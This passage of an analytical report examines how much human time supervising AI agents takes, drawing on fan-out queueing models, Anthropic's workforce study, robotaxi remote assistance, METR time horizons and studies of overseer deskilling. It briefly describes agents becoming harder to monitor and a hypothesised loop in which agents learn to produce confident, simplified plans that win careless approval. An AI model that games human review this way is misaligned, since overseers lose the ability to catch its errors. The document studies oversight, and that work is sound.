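The supposed fan-out is six, but with six agents only four are working at any moment. Going from six agents to 12 increases output by less than a quarter, makes the average wait four times as long and leaves the supervisor no time for anything else. The formula that includes waiting time gives too low a number. With the 5.7-minute wait, it gives a fan-out of about three, yet going from three agents to six would raise the number of requests answered from seven an hour to 12.

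Waits also depend on how much requests differ in length. Suppose nine out of ten take one minute and the tenth, a long code review, takes 31. The average is still four minutes, but in the version where requests keep arriving, the average wait at 80% use rises from 16 minutes to about 48, because quick questions get stuck behind long reviews. Always answering the quick ones first would cut the average wait to about 17 minutes, but the long reviews would then wait about an hour.

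Doing this requires knowing which requests are quick or urgent before opening them. In Hochstein (2026), *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, an engineer at Anthropic compares agents to children who sound equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an older idea from research on human-machine teams, that a machine can choose a good moment to interrupt only if it has some model of what its human partner is doing.

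### How agents differ from robots

A robot that has stopped at a tree is easy to spot, but an agent can misread its instructions after eight minutes and spend the next 12 producing plausible work that nobody can use. Neglect time calculated from the log would be 20 minutes, giving a fan-out of six. The agent worked acceptably for only eight of those minutes, so the correct fan-out is three. To measure neglect time properly, someone has to review a sample of runs and find where each one went wrong.

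The supervisor's habits also affect the figure. Olsen and Goodrich noted that people who don't trust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time and so lowers fan-out. Careless review raises it. Someone who spends one minute on each result instead of four has a calculated fan-out of 21, even if they miss most of the errors. Two fan-outs are therefore comparable only if the supervisors catch a similar share of errors.

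Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of agents, because the supervisor has more tasks to keep in mind. If remembering each task takes two extra minutes, the fan-out in the example drops from six to 4.3. Longer runs may leave more to review. If 20 minutes of agent work needs four minutes of review and 40 minutes needs eight, the fan-out stays at six.

Cummings and Mitchell simulated identical drones that worked independently, but coding agents often work on the same files, so one agent's change can break another's. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar limit called task saturation. Robots that all start in the same corner get in each other's way, and a third robot is useless if there are only two targets. A project with two separable jobs can't make good use of six agents, even if the supervisor has time for them.

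Waiting usually does less harm in software work, though. A drone uses fuel while it waits, but a finished code change can often sit for an hour without causing much trouble, so a developer can accept much longer queues than a drone operator can. Developers also have other things to do, and if they can give agents only half their working time, the basic formula gives a limit of three agents instead of six.

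### Measuring fan-out directly

Measuring fan-out directly is safer, because the two times are hard to measure and affect each other. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. Similarly, a team could have each supervisor run two, four, six or eight agents on randomly chosen days, and compare how much accepted work they produce. The team should also plant errors in the agents' work, since output may keep rising after supervisors have stopped checking properly. The main drawback, which Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge, is that this method takes many trials.

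Their other method is to give someone more robots than they can use and count at regular intervals how many are working effectively. This needs fewer trials, but if the method is used for AI agents, someone has to check that the agents counted as working are still on course.

Researchers can also use a measured fan-out to estimate mental work that logs don't record. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* relates fan-out to the time a robot stays active and the time a person spends on it, so researchers can calculate the person's time from the other two. Suppose agents work for an average of 20 minutes after each instruction, and a fully occupied supervisor keeps four of them running. Each instruction must then take about five minutes of attention (20 ÷ 4). If the logs show only three minutes of reading and typing, the supervisor probably spends the other two thinking or finding their place.

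### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The most detailed figures on people running many agents come from one company, Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's own staff. According to a Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers used employment and usage records, output figures, surveys, calendars, internal messages and interview scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees.

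By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to one. Neither ratio measures fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once. The researchers included the hours of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, so one session with five subagents can log six hours in an hour. Agents can also run at night, and six hours for each hour of a 40-hour week is 240 agent-hours, an average of 1.4 agents running around the clock. The researchers assumed the 40-hour week, and if employees actually worked 50 hours, the six-to-one ratio would fall to 4.8 to one.

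### What the 80% waiting time means

Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck on agents' output. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

One possible explanation is that employees have more agents than they can keep up with. The supervisor in the earlier example would need about 25 agents for queueing alone to leave each one idle 80% of the time. But a single agent could be idle just as much if the person supervising it is unhurried. The median turn in Anthropic's February study of Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. If someone then takes three minutes to read the result and reply, the agent is idle 80% of the time.

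Nights could also account for much of the waiting. Suppose a session includes three hours of agent work and one hour of waiting during the day, then stays open for 12 hours overnight. It is idle for 81% of the time overall but only 25% of the daytime. The researchers excluded waits of more than 30 minutes when they counted agent-hours. If the 80% figure includes those longer waits, it may reflect when people go home more than how overloaded they are. Publishing the figure for working hours alone would show whether it does.

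Agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which one agent managed others as they built 11 features for a phone app. Although the managing agent approved the plans, the model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The other categories of time included builds, tests and checks in a phone simulator. After some changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features. A team that wants faster results should find out how much of the delay comes from people before asking them to answer sooner.

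Hochstein's more basic objection is that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for an answer uses little computing power, while a person who keeps stopping to answer loses time on their own work. The share of time agents spend waiting is useful for finding delays in urgent work, but a team that tried to reduce it everywhere could make supervision more demanding for little benefit.

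### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents write. The calculation converts each token, the unit of text that a language model produces, into 0.75 words and assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the weekly totals for several groups:

| Group | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
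|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who set aside ten hours a week could read about 2% of what their agents wrote. Much of that text may not need reading, because it is passing commentary or drafts that the agent later replaced. But the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is fast for code that the reader has to check. At this volume, engineers can't supervise these agents by reading everything, so they depend on tests, summaries, sampling or other agents to decide what deserves their attention.

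### Managing agents as a job

Employees responded by spending more of their Claude sessions on meta-work, which here means writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing work for other agents, building dashboards and monitors, and documenting ways of working. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in fall 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein reports that it was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. An automatic classifier produced these figures from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

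The increase is probably too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on an article in the *Guardian*, says that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents. A session might last two minutes or an afternoon, and people do plenty of work outside Claude, so the share of working time could be much higher or lower. One-line summaries also make it hard to tell whether somebody was building a monitor for agents or for an ordinary product.

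Fortin (2026) also reports, in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, that the number of standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. Fortin, whose company sells software for managing agents' requests, treats each instruction as a question that no agent will ask again. But instructions go out of date. Agents kept asking one employee for T-shirts and mugs because an old document still named that person as the contact for company merchandise. The fan-out formula leaves out the time people spend maintaining instructions, because that work isn't part of any one agent's interaction time.

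Meetings take up more time too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in them than a year earlier, and that the increase was 16% among technical staff who don't manage people. The company's growth explains some of this. Meetings still limit how many agents one person can supervise, because people can't easily review an agent's work during them.

The study offers some evidence that the extra output isn't careless. Code commits, the units in which engineers save their changes, rose about fivefold per engineer between December 2025 and August 2026. The researchers compared each person's agent-written and hand-written code from the same month and part of the project, and found no difference in how much of it people deleted or reversed within 90 days. The comparison is fairly careful, but it can miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and people may give agents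 the easier changes. The researchers also warn that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or more value to the business.

### Fewer junior hires

The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires also fell, from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and the junior share of its existing technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) cites the study's April survey, in which about one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Managers also put more weight on judgment and autonomy when assessing candidates, which could affect who learns to supervise agents later.

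These figures are shares, and the company tripled in size in a year. If its technical hiring had also tripled, a fall from 27% to 9% would mean the same number of junior hires as before. The managers' answers make AI a likely cause of some of the change, but they don't show how much came from supervising agents rather than from agents doing tasks juniors used to do.

Anthropic sells the agents it studied. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. By reporting that people are the bottleneck, Anthropic admits a problem but also implies that its agents are productive enough to outpace people. Outsiders can't check the results because the company published only charts and totals.

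Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, so the hiring pattern seems less peculiar to Anthropic, although all 58 companies are its customers. Interviews also can't show whether agents at those companies wait as long, or produce as much unread text, as they do at Anthropic. Few employers have staff who know agents as well as Anthropic's do or can use them as freely, so Anthropic's ratios are a poor basis for planning another company's staffing.

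### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis have had to solve a similar staffing problem. When a car can't find a way past a double-parked truck, it can request help from a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path while the car still drives itself.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, said in November 2023 that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles and received help 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. If a car needs help 3% of the time, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 33. At that rate, assistants with 15 to 20 cars each would have been busy only 45% to 60% of the time. The spare capacity makes sense because a car stuck in traffic needs an answer within seconds. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, so these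 figures describe older technology.

Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is more than twice Cruise's ratio, but the two aren't directly comparable because Cruise's figure was for cars in driverless operation, while some of Waymo's vehicles would have been parked or charging. Measuring how hard the assistants work would also require the number of requests per mile and the length of each one.

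Small changes in those numbers matter a lot at Waymo's scale. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California in September. One extra one-minute request for every ten rides would add 85 hours of work a day. Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, so counting requests per ride would also give a different impression from counting them per mile.

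Remote assistants have another advantage over developers, because any free assistant can take the next request. If ten people each have their own queue of four-minute requests and are busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 16 minutes. If they share one queue, the average wait falls to about 50 seconds, because a request waits only when all ten are busy.

A team of developers could share its agents' requests in the same way, but only for requests that a colleague can judge without knowing the whole project. Someone with no background can look at a camera image and tell a car to go around a truck. But a colleague may need half an hour to learn what a database is for before deciding whether an agent should restructure it, which would take more time than the shared queue saves.

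## Testing whether the cost grows with autonomy

An agent is more autonomous when it does more work between one human input and the next. People step in less often with such an agent, but they also tend to give it more and bigger jobs. The oversight burden can therefore fall per hour of agent work, stay the same per task and still rise in total, so anyone who says it is growing or shrinking has to specify which of these they mean.

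### One formula and three scales

A single formula connects them:

weekly human minutes = tasks × (interventions per task × minutes per intervention + review minutes per task) + meta-work

Minutes per intervention should include the time the supervisor needs to get back into other work, and review minutes should include time spent on repairs by hand. The formula leaves out mental effort.

In this invented case, a supervisor switches to a more autonomous agent and gives it more work.

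| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week | 10 | 60 |
| Agent work per task | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| Interventions per task | 12 | 2 |
| Minutes per intervention | 1.5 | 4 |
| Review minutes per task | 10 | 15 |
| Meta-work per week | none | 300 minutes |
| Total human minutes per week | 280 | 1,680 |
| Human minutes per task | 28 | 28 |
| Human minutes per agent-hour | 56 | 9.3 |

Weekly supervision time is 10 × (12 × 1.5 + 10) = 280 minutes in the first case and 60 × (2 × 4 + 15) + 300 = 1,680 minutes in the second. Supervision time per agent-hour falls by five sixths and supervision time per task doesn't change, but the weekly total grows from less than five hours to 28.

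Supervision time per agent-hour helps a team plan how many agents to run at once. Without meta-work, the basic fan-out formula gives about two agents before the switch and nearly nine after it. Supervision time per task helps the team decide whether to give an agent a particular kind of job, and total supervision time helps it check whether the work fits into the week. A manager who looked only at the time per agent-hour might give this supervisor more agents, even though supervision already takes up most of a 40-hour week.

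Both weeks had 120 interventions, so counting them would show no change. Of the 1,400 extra minutes, 800 come from review, 300 from longer interventions and 300 from meta-work.

The supervision time per task also depends on volume, because the 300 minutes of meta-work are fixed in this example. At ten tasks a week, the new arrangement would take 53 minutes per task, almost twice as long as the old one. The two take the same time at 60 tasks a week. A small pilot can therefore make autonomy look more time-consuming even if it would save time at a larger scale.

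None of the three scales measures how much useful work the agents did. If each three-hour task is worth six half-hour ones, the supervisor gets 36 times as much work for six times as much supervision. But a struggling agent can take three hours to do a small job.

### The case that the burden falls

More capable agents make fewer mistakes, so people should intervene less and spend less time on corrections. Consistent with this, interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code also fell, from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions.

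That fall could mean that agents leave fewer faults behind, but the number of repair sessions may not have fallen. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions over the same period. If people started twice as many sessions, repair sessions would rise from 33 out of 100 to 38 out of 200.

Supporters of this view can also argue that people choose to take on more tasks. The supervisor in the example could have stayed at ten tasks a week, and the total would have fallen as long as meta-work took less than 50 minutes. Spending 28 hours a week on supervision may also be worthwhile if the same work would take 200 hours by hand. This argument is strong when supervisors control their own workload, but weaker when an employer sets the target, as at the software company that told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged.

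### The case that it rises

The opposite argument starts with the number of tasks, but the effort of supervising each task could rise too, because a more autonomous agent produces more to check. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. A typical session had about four turns, which would make 9,600 words, or 40 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute.

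The result in the invented example depends most on whether review time grows with output. The example assumes that reviewing three hours of agent work takes only five minutes longer than reviewing half an hour of work. If review time grew in proportion instead, each task would need 60 minutes of review, and the weekly total would be 4,380 minutes, or 73 hours. The supervisor would have to review less carefully or give the agent fewer tasks.

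People may be able to skip most of the review when they can trust the results, but current models aren't always reliable enough for that. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so someone would still have had to check and improve the output.

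Review could take even longer outside software. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. They also list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures when many agents interact, but they don't measure how often this happens.

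Monitoring software could do some of the checking, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. In the formula, that would probably mean more meta-work to maintain the monitors, more human review, or both.

### Which decisions people keep

The remaining interventions may also be harder. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

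Claude works for longer stretches without supervision when users leave the planning to it. It took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Agents therefore seem to gain most of their independence when people stop deciding on the approach, although users may hand over planning mainly on tasks that need many steps anyway.

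Counting decisions can exaggerate how much time the user saves. Suppose a session involves ten planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, split between user and agent in the average proportions, so the user makes seven planning decisions and eight execution decisions. If each planning decision takes three minutes and each execution decision takes 20 seconds, the user spends just under 24 minutes on them. If the agent took over those eight execution decisions, the user would make 53% fewer decisions but save only 11% of the time.

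The study didn't time any decisions, so it can't show how much harder planning is. It also relied on a model to interpret the transcripts. Anthropic checked these interpretations against automatic records and a stronger model but found them hard to validate at scale. More importantly, the study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic says a substantial share of activity is non-interactive, with nobody there to exchange messages with the agent. The most autonomous work is likely to happen in those sessions.

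Other evidence suggests that agents still have trouble with some of the judgments that people still make themselves. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff still had to read the designs to judge them, so handing a hard decision to an agent doesn't necessarily save people time.

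### What older automation did to workload

Psychologists have compared degrees of automation directly, though mostly with machines much simpler than today's agents. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. They distinguished four stages of work: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A medical system, for example, might flag unusual symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took over a later stage.

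The original experiments used different measures, so the researchers ranked the results within each experiment and calculated how closely those ranks followed the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
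|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task at the same time | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance on the main task after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

With more automation, people clearly did better while the machine worked, but they did worse when it failed and they had to take over by hand. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

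The workload result is less certain. Ratings fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no pattern in four, and the average was of borderline statistical significance. Because the method used ranks, the −0.24 doesn't mean that workload fell by 24%. The results suggest that more automation usually made a task somewhat easier to supervise, with clear exceptions.

The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments that compared systems that only analyze information with systems that also choose an action. There the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though judging by the individual results, the second figure seems to rest on just two experiments. If the pattern holds for coding agents, they are already in the riskier group even under manual approval, because the agent chooses the command and the person only accepts or refuses it. Onnasch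 and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing actions where taking over is a serious concern.

These results are mainly about the cost per task, because the experiments gave people a set job to do. They can't show how many more tasks people would take on if each became easier. The researchers note that people who use their spare attention to get more done may lose track of what the automation is doing. In that case, the detection rate would fall as the total cost rose.

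Critics doubt that such experiments can predict much about real workplaces. In a reply to David Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple tests. Most of the 18 experiments used students, which adds to that doubt. Results also vary within a single technology. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found unsuitable levels of workload with partly automated driving, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test for the lumberjack effect in agents, but its numbers can't be used as values in the formula.

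### Why longer tasks don't mean longer supervision

The best-known measure of how much agents can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time.

Estimated time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time at about 129 days, with a margin of error from 104 to 158. If that pace has continued since Opus 4.6, the best models of December 2026 have a horizon of roughly 60 hours.

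Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used in the spring. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In November, it published new results that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in that report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI R&D capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

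The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, each doubling doesn't represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

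Even a perfect estimate of the horizon wouldn't show how long people spend supervising. The horizon is the time a person would need to do the task, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in two or three hours. In actual use, the median Claude Code turn lasted only about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's February study.

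METR's tests also leave out most of the supervisor's work, because the instructions are complete and a program can score the results. In ordinary work, somebody has to write the instructions and judge the results. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

A 50% success rate can create work for supervisors. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who can't tell these groups apart in advance has to check every result. Learning to recognize the tasks the agent always fails lets a team stop delegating them and save the review time, so two teams with the same agent could spend quite different amounts of time on supervision.

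In METR's own testing, people take longer than agents. Its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks (elapsed time, not hours of work), partly because the software breaks down and partly because several people check suspicious runs. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes.

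Supervision could become more or less of a burden as agents' horizons grow. A team that keeps giving its agents two-hour tasks will probably have fewer failures to correct, but one that moves on to 12-hour tasks may face just as many failures as before, with much more work to inspect each time.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Comparing people who already give agents different amounts of autonomy can't show whether autonomy itself changes how much work supervision takes, because those people also differ in skill and choose different work. Anthropic found that a prompt from someone it rated a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Experts might spend less time supervising each action simply because they know more.

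A better experiment would have the same people work on the same tasks, with the level of autonomy assigned at random. METR came closest with its fixed research task, but it randomly assigned the model, so the result can't show what would happen if people gave the same model more freedom.

The first part of the experiment would measure the cost per task. Forty developers could each complete 12 tasks with the same model and the same sandbox, four under each of three settings:

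- the agent needs approval for every command and edit
- the agent works in auto mode but can ask questions
- the agent works until it has finished, and the developer only reviews the result

People learn from doing a task, so each task would go to a different developer in each setting. In every setting, work would count as finished only when it met the same standard, however many corrections that took. With 160 tasks per setting, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in minutes per task between two settings, if two thirds of similar tasks take between half and double the typical human time.

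If the researchers supply the tasks, they also avoid a problem from METR's second productivity trial, in which developers held back work they didn't want to do without AI. Some people may still ignore their assigned setting, for example by approving every command without reading it. The researchers should keep those people's tasks in the group they were assigned to, since leaving them out would remove the people who found that setting most tiresome. They could also use Anthropic's method of attributing decisions to check whether the settings changed who decided what.

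The tasks should include seeded errors and a few planned breakdowns, in which the agent stops halfway and the developer has to finish by hand. The breakdowns would test for the lumberjack effect and show how many minutes it adds.

A fixed list of tasks can't show what happens to the total, because people can't delegate more when each task takes less effort to supervise. In a second part, the researchers would randomly assign whole teams to one setting each for about three months and let them choose how many tasks to give their agents. They would record every term in the formula and the amount of accepted work. They would assign whole teams because colleagues share standing instructions and monitors, and three months would give that meta-work time to show its benefits. This part would need many teams, so it would suit a large company or several companies working together.

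If minutes per task fell in the first part and total minutes rose in the second, autonomy would have reduced the time spent supervising each task, and people would have used the time saved to delegate more. If minutes per task rose in the first part, longer output or harder decisions would have added more time than fewer interventions saved. If both the minutes and the detection rate fell, at least some of the apparent time saving would have come from people checking less.

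A single team can run a smaller version of the first part by recording how long each task should take, then choosing the task's autonomy setting at random, for a month or two. The team would get a fair estimate of its own cost per task, but not of how much its total cost would grow if everyone switched to more autonomy.

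## Deciding who can do the supervising

Two people can spend the same ten minutes reviewing an agent's work and catch very different faults, so the value of a team's supervision time depends partly on who does the supervising. Neither job titles nor enthusiasm for AI reliably predict who will do it well.

### What a supervisor needs

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar that brought together specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They concluded that effective oversight depends on "epistemic access" (being able to find out what is going on), "causal power" (being able to change it), self-control and fitting intentions. For somebody supervising an agent, that means:

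- knowing the task well enough to recognize a wrong method behind a plausible answer
- seeing what the agent did, and not only its own summary
- having the authority to stop it, including the necessary passwords and a manager who will accept the delay
- having enough time for the number of decisions that arrive
- staying in practice, both at the work itself and at finding faults in work that someone else has done

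Strength in one of these rarely makes up for a gap in another. An expert who sees only summaries will miss a false summary. An alert junior employee who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent may get that permission too late.

### Testing a candidate

The best way to test candidates is to have them look for faults taken from the work they would supervise. Their confidence and their familiarity with agents are poor substitutes for this test. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill made a measurable difference but familiarity with agents did not.

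A team could collect 30 faults from its own past projects, preferably ones that people discovered only after accepting the result. The candidate then reviews work containing these faults, mixed with ordinary results, at the normal pace over several weeks. An experienced colleague stays responsible for the real work in the meantime.

With a pass mark of 20 out of 30, someone who catches 80% of such faults would pass about 97% of the time, and someone who catches half would pass about 5% of the time. A shorter test is much less reliable. With ten faults and a pass mark of seven, the weaker candidate would pass 17% of the time and the stronger one would fail 12% of the time. The team should also record how many sound results the candidate rejects.

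This tests knowledge and attention but not authority. To test authority, the team can run a drill in which an agent starts deleting files in a disposable copy of the system, and time how long the candidate takes to stop it. Langer and colleagues list time to resolution as a possible measure of an overseer's interventions. The team may also find that the candidate doesn't have permission to stop the agent.

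### The argument that oversight wears people down

A candidate who passes may not stay competent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they warn that people who hand over work lose practice and lose track of the details. Supervisors then rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation.

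Their main addition is a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions to the models' output. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, this training may reward agents for producing confident, simplified plans, which make careless approval more likely. The three researchers present this loop as a possibility and report no measured case.

Mitchell and her coauthors also answer several objections. Critics might say that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent's user has to keep track of a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. Another objection is that better logs and explanations would solve the problem. They reply that people need critical skills to use an explanation, and that a wrong explanation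 can increase misplaced trust. Others expect better-trained agents to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and her coauthors reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that people's preferences are a poor training signal because people like agreeable answers.

These replies are convincing about attention because research on monitoring and rare targets supports them. The claim about lasting loss of skill needs different evidence. The position paper has no experiment of its own, and some of the studies it cites are only loosely related to supervision. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show that they became worse at catching an agent's errors. A more direct test would measure how well people work without AI, before and after they get used to having it.

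### Endoscopists who got used to AI

Doctors have come closest to running that test. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The doctors then worked with the software on some days and without it on others.

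The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The margin of error puts this drop of six percentage points between 1.6 and 10.5 points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

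The study can't show that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of centers that carried on without AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), a specialist at Stanford, adds in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that unmeasured differences between the two groups of patients probably remained.

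The AI-assisted examinations give another reason for caution. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had the software. Their skills may have declined by more than the software could make up for. But a change in patients or workload that reduced detection in every examination would produce the same pattern.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without the software. If so, their performance could recover once they stopped expecting its help.

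### Whether the effect lasts

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

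| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results were reliably different after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but almost none of that gain remained once it was off, after adjustment for differences between patients.

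This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, and doctors who were already good at detection improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal", but three years of ordinary practice could also explain the improvement. A recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

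The medical results make a temporary drop in unaided performance plausible, but they don't establish permanent skill loss. They may understate the risk from agents, because a doctor using marking software still guides the instrument and examines the bowel, while a developer may hand an agent the entire job. No study here followed people who supervise agents and tested their unaided skill over time.

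Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI. Half a day every two weeks would take 5% of a supervisor's working time, which counts toward the oversight burden as meta-work. To find out whether the practice is worth the time, a team could assign a random half of its supervisors to it and give every supervisor the same seeded-error test six months later.

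### Where future supervisors will come from

Experienced supervisors have skills to maintain, but newcomers who use agents from their first day may never acquire them. The falling share of junior hires at Anthropic suggests that some companies are also training fewer newcomers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that an organization could end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

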